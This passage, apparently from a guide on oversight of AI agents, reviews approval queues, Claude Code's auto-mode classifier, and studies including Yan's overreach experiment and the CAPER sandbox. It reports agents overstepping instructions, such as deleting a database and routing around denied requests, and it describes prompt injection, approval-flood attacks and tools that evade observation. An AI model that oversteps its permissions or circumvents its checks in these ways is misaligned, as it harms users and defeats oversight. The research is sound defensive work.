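The scope of "always allow" varies even within OpenClaw. For a shell command, it covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. Permissions saved before version 2026.8.1 were not tied to a folder, and OpenClaw no longer accepts them. For a scheduled job, it covers one exact command in that job and lasts until the user revokes it, unless they set an expiry date. For some add-on tools, it covers every use of the tool, whatever the arguments. The user has to check which scope applies before pressing the button.

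Users also write broad permissions themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% had a rule for all shell commands and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with `python`". Such a rule is almost as broad as allowing all shell commands, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other commands.

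### Actions that never reach the queue

An approval queue holds only the actions its rule covers. OpenClaw's command approvals, for example, apply to shell commands on the user's computer. An email that the agent sends through an add-on or a website bypasses this queue, so the user needs a separate rule for that route.

The same problem arises when the rule names a program but the danger depends on how the agent uses it. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with `curl`, and if PocketOS had put `curl` on an allowlist to save time, that command would have run without an approval request. An approved command can also do more than its name suggests, since OpenClaw doesn't require separate approval for each file the command changes.

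Before relying on an approval queue, the user can list every way the agent can send, delete or buy something, and test each one with a harmless action. If an action goes through without a request for approval, the queue doesn't cover it, and the user can add a rule for it or remove the tool.

### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the requests they receive from agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only at one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

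In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete data or to gain more permissions, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. The survey also asked which requests people were more or less willing to allow.

| Request or situation | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
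| The access has clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| The request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Never allow | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Never allow | 58.9% |
| Full administrative rights | Never allow | 56.1% |

Most of these answers are sensible, but the first can mislead, because read-only access doesn't prevent leaks. Users who readily approve read-only requests still need to notice which file the agent is asking to read.

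Some interviewees described paying less attention to approval requests. One said, "This really is exhausting." Another got used to seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". A third approves them without much thought when rushing to deliver something. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, because respondents were judging themselves. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about permissions.

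Harnesses usually treat a denial as applying to one action, and the agent looks for another way to finish the task. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to choose between "don't read my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password". Until harnesses offer that choice, a user who means the second can say so when refusing, but the only way to enforce it is to remove the agent's access to the password.

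### What approval rates can show

Li and colleagues found less careful habits than Salerno and colleagues did. Before their experiment, they asked 16 people who use agents how they handle approval requests. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The sample is too small to estimate a percentage for all users, but both teams describe the same habit.

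Anthropic has far more data, but only about its own product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's figure in August 2026 was 97%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users use full auto-approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If 3 requests in 100 deserve a refusal, a user who judges every request correctly approves 97%. Anthropic says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But when users approve nearly every request, most interruptions change nothing, and people learn to stop reading them. Automatic approvals and other lapses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied.

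An attacker who controls an agent could exploit this fatigue by flooding the user with approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues checked seven harnesses and similar systems, and none limited the number of requests within a run. Their own gateway limits the number of waiting requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Even so, the simulated human approver eventually gave in to 45% to 60% of the floods. Limits on volume help, but a sudden pile of requests is still a good reason to stop the agent.

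### Asking less often

An assistant processing 60 emails might read all of them, archive 40, draft 10 replies, send 5 and delete 5 messages. If every action needs approval, the user answers 120 questions. Reading, archiving and drafting are easy to reverse or change nothing, so the user can allow them without approval and answer only 10 questions. If the assistant presents the five deletions as one list, six questions remain, and the user is more likely to read each one. Reading still needs protection against leaks, but a network limit provides that better than 60 prompts.

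Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that an approval request show whether the user can undo the action and how. Isolation further reduces the number of requests, because an agent that works on a separate copy of the files can edit them without asking.

Narrower permissions also help. ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, offers choices such as "allow searches in this folder" instead of only "allow once" and "always allow". For each call, a language model describes where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call changes. A conventional program compares this description with the user's earlier decisions, allows the call if they cover it, and otherwise asks the user. The user can also set firm rules in plain language, for example that no file outside the project may go to an outsider.

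In the experiment, the 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Each permission had a narrow scope, so participants could answer fewer questions without giving the agent full access to a tool. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls based on an earlier answer, and fifteen participants preferred it. In the 50 recorded work sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, although the researchers counted those calls using their own definition of a boundary.

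The system's language model took 4.7 seconds to describe each call, which would be tiresome in a session with hundreds of calls, though the researchers expect that preparing descriptions in advance would remove most of the delay. The system also failed to make 3 of the participants' 48 firm rules enforceable, including "don't touch my photos", which was too vague.

Users can also reduce the number of approval requests by reviewing the whole plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the separate commands are for, so a user can see that a "cleanup" includes deleting old backups. But people also reject plans because they dislike the proposed design, so the 39% doesn't measure attention to safety. Approving a plan also doesn't force the agent to follow it, so the queue should still hold the few steps that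 would do lasting damage, even if the plan mentioned them.

### Letting a second model answer

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most of the decisions to its classifier. The review works in three stages:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read or search, edits inside the project, and anything covered by the user's narrower permission rules. It sets aside very broad rules, such as those for all Python commands.
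2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, and it leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again with more reasoning. If it still objects, Claude receives a refusal with the reason and can try something safer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. A separate check scans the contents of files and web pages and warns Claude about suspicious text.

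Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the classifier. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the most important test, it let through 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", or about nine of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. This fits Wang and colleagues' objection that a model that judges actions against the user's request can't be more precise than the request. A person can supply the missing information, but only if they are asked and read the question.

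Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, auto mode missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

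Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the models provided nearly all the resistance. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review. With Codex's review feature on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, compared with 19.03% with full access and no review. Full access may also have removed protections other than review, and OpenAI has since updated the feature.

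Independent results are less favourable to auto mode. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 deliberately unclear tasks in running servers and releasing software, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions in auto mode, it stopped 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond earlier approvals. They point out that auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has already permitted.

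Auto mode is therefore an improvement for people who would otherwise switch the prompts off, and Anthropic recommends it mainly for them. It is a worse trade-off for people who do read each request. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised users to keep running it in isolated environments, and the company still tells them to review important changes to live systems themselves.

OpenClaw can combine the two kinds of review. In its own `auto` mode, commands on the allowlist run directly and a model reviews most of the others. The model can allow a low-risk or medium-risk command once, refuse it with a reason, or pass it to the user. OpenClaw always sends some commands to the user because it can't determine what they would load. If the reviewing model works well, fewer and more serious requests reach the user's phone at night, and those that nobody answers are still refused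 when they time out.

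## Do approvals stop unwanted actions? Three experiments

An approval queue protects users only if they refuse the actions they don't want. In August 2026, Yan tested how often people refuse them. The 113 participants, all US residents from outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day in a session of about 11 minutes.

### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

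The assistant sorted the participant's inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for these jobs, such as booking the $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to call the airport to confirm the flight, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read the participant's bank transactions and private messages.

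Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group allowed or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a language model passed to them, and the rest ran automatically. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

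| | Approve every action | Approve what the model passes on | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules got the weakest protection. After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked less than the group helped by a model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

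The rules didn't reliably save time either. They reduced the number of requests, but setting them took up much of the time saved. The saving should grow over a longer period, because people set the rules only once.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule blocks nothing by itself, so most of the rules only postponed the decision.

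The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 became approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them by hand, so 148 overreach actions ran in all.

Approval rates varied a lot between actions.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Approve what the model passes on | Set rules first |
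|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask". Those who chose "never" didn't see the request, so the people who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. If the two people who chose "allow" and the ten who chose "never" are included, the assistant read the private messages of 19 out of 35 people, or 54%, which is still well above 35%.

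Yan didn't ask people for their reasons, so the experiment can't show why those who had set rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

Participants also approved some actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 overreach requests matched an action to which the same person had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. The wording may be one reason. The earlier question described the assistant reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the approval request said only "Read your private messages", so participants had to remember that they hadn't asked for this. All three groups saw the same wording, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may help explain why even the most careful group approved 40% of the overreach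 requests.

A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both unrequested readings without stopping any necessary work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would try, and a permanent ban may have seemed too strict. A "never" rule for spending would have been too strict, because it would also have blocked the airport ride. Yan suggests letting users build narrower rules from their repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to a person they have approved before and asking about anyone new. The settings page could also show examples of the requests that an "ask" rule will send back.

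In the group helped by a model, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, along with three necessary ones, and people then approved 46% of the overreach. If the system had refused those ten actions instead of asking for approval, it would have blocked all the overreach, but the assistant couldn't have booked the ride, thrown away an advertising email or deleted a duplicate itinerary. The model made only one decision per action on a scripted day, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Claude Code's auto mode has missed many actions in harder tests.

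### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody in the experiment could lose money or have their messages read. People may be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful after months with an assistant that has caused no trouble. An 11-minute session is too short to measure approval fatigue.

The label "overreach" means only that the task didn't require the action. Someone who approved the call to the airport may have been glad of it, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Even without that call, people with rules still approved 61% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 32% for people asked to approve every action.

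Yan, the study's only author, registered the main analyses before collecting the data. The recruitment is a weakness because Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, but ended up with only 16 usable participants in the rules group and recruited 19 more for that group alone. These later participants could have differed from the others. They didn't create the result, though, because the rules also blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action in the original random sample of 94 people.

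In real use, the rules could also fail because software would have to sort the tools into categories and might make mistakes. Yan avoided such mistakes in the experiment by fixing the categories beforehand. When a language model sorted tools by their descriptions in a separate test, 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped got through.

Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including the group with the weakest protection. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. They were checking finished code rather than answering approval requests. Still, users have little reason to treat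 feeling in control of an agent as evidence that they are.

### A harmless request at the end of a harmful sequence

Each request in Yan's simulation described the whole action, but sometimes the danger comes from what the agent did earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to save every row of the invoices in a file called `report.csv`. The agent then requests approval to email this file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the email would break the user's restriction.

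*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps people notice such cases. Its 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. Another added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement above the buttons. In the invoice case, the user read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The user still had to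 decide whether this broke the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

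Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, people who used the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who used the log. But with only 20 people per screen, the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have made no difference.

Better screens also made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests. This increase was small compared with the drop in unsafe approvals, but in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are legitimate, most refusals would be of legitimate requests. Answering 60 requests a day would also take about 33 minutes on the ledger, compared with about 16 on the simplest screen.

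The ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest showing the chain as a diagram or step by step. People who used the ledger also approved 7 of 40 requests where the violation was visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient.

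The statements on the screen were correct in this experiment, but in practice software has to work out which data went into which file. The researchers tested their program on this task, without participants, in 120 situations that broke a restriction. It detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When it had access to only part of the agent's activity, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A home setup in which the agent works through several unrelated add-ons could easily have such gaps.

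The program can also block actions without asking anyone. With two small open models as agents, this reduced the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. It also stopped each agent from completing four legitimate jobs it would otherwise have finished. The researchers therefore suggest letting the software decide the cases it can and leaving the uncertain ones to a person.

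### CAPER: running the command before approving it

A log of past actions doesn't help when the danger is in the command the agent is about to run. Suppose the user asks the agent to remove old build files and build the program again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on the project's `Makefile`, so anyone who reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete just the build folder or also the source code and Git history.

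Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called CAPER that runs the command first and asks for approval afterwards. The agent works in a container without internet access, and each command goes through these steps:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output, so the agent doesn't see it yet.
3. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, then condenses this into a short report.
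4. An approver reads the report along with the user's request, the conversation and the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it throws away the changed container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The approver in these experiments was always a language model, never a person. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna. In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

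To test CAPER, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects in the tests of the file system YoloFS. In each task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
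|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| CAPER's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Without the report, the same model still prevented a lot of damage, but it also blocked most of the harmless twins. Asking a model to read the files and predict the effects reduced the damage even further but didn't reduce the false refusals, because the approver remained unsure. Running the command therefore helped mainly by letting the approver recognise harmless commands.

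False refusals matter because harmful commands are rare in normal use. If 10 of 1,000 commands were harmful and these rates held, CAPER would stop about eight of the harmful commands and wrongly block about 10 harmless ones. The same model without the report would wrongly block more than 600, so most users would soon switch it off.

The 1.0% figure may be too optimistic for everyday work. The researchers also tested CAPER on SABER, a set of 682 programming tasks with hidden dangers such as leaked passwords and weakened security settings. CAPER reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Many of those refusals were probably justified, since every task contained a hidden danger. But the agent completed fewer tasks safely, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without an approver, and it more often gave up or stopped to ask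 the user.

A SABER task cost $0.019 with CAPER, counting the calls to both models, and $0.006 without an approver. The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and a task needed about ten decisions, so approval would add roughly half a minute per task. That delay would matter little in an overnight job but would be noticeable in a quick conversation.

For the comparison with auto mode, Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's software with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure the version customers use. They also built the set of twins themselves and corrected SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0%, still the lowest of the systems they compared.

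### Why CAPER cannot preview an email

CAPER can run a command before approval only because it can undo the result, and it can undo only changes inside the container. If the command sent an email during the trial run, the email would go out before anyone had approved it, and CAPER could not undo that.

CAPER therefore keeps the internet switched off during the trial. When a command tries to connect to a website, it fails, and the report lists the destination, the program that tried to connect and the files that program had read beforehand. This can reveal an attempt to send out a password file. But the report can't show what the website would have done with the request, because the request never arrived.

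The PocketOS deletion shows the limit of CAPER. CAPER would have recorded an attempted connection to Railway, but the files in the container would have stayed the same. The approver would still have had to recognise the danger from the word `volumeDelete` in the command. The researchers suggest sending such requests to a proxy that records them and returns placeholder answers. The approver could then see the full request, but still wouldn't know what it would do on Railway's computers.

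The trial can also miss harm inside the container. A malicious tool might detect that it is being observed and act harmlessly, or set up something that does damage later. An attacker might also split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to CAPER in these ways.

### What applies to a person's own agent

The experiments measured different things, and in all of them bad actions were much more common than they normally are.

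| Experiment | Who approved | How common bad requests were | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | An action beyond the task ran |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers from social media | 6 of 12 requests | A person approved a request that broke the user's restriction |
| Wu and colleagues, twin tasks | A language model | 102 of 204 tasks | A tool destroyed a file |

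For this reason, the percentages don't carry over to a user who may see one dangerous request in a month. A test by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers comes closer. The testers took part in a coding study without knowing what it measured. Partway through, the research company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

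Anthropic published this test to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, their results differ greatly from those of the volunteers, who refused 45% of the unsafe requests with the simplest screen, perhaps partly because they saw so many. Someone who relies on approvals at home will probably be closer to Anthropic's testers, especially late in a long session.

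These results also complicate the advice to ask less often. In Yan's simulation, people who set rules received fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, but didn't judge them more strictly. Asking less often probably helps most in long sessions, where Anthropic found that attention declined, but it doesn't make people refuse an action that sounds useful.

The finding about "ask" rules does carry over, because it follows from how such rules work. If a user never wants an agent to read their bank transactions, they might still approve it on a busy afternoon under an "ask" rule. A "never" rule prevents this, as does removing the agent's access to the account. "Ask" is appropriate for actions that the user sometimes wants, as long as they accept that they will occasionally approve the wrong one.

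The benefit of showing more information probably carries over too, though it may be larger or smaller. Users can get some of this benefit without new software by writing their restrictions down where they can see them and opening an attachment before they approve an email. In the invoice example, opening `report.csv` would have revealed the raw rows.

CAPER's method works for anyone whose agent runs commands that only change files. A user can copy the project into a container without internet access, run a questionable command there and compare the files before and after. The protection depends on who reads the comparison. When a weaker model read CAPER's report, a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in damage. Nobody has yet tested how a tired person would do with the same report.
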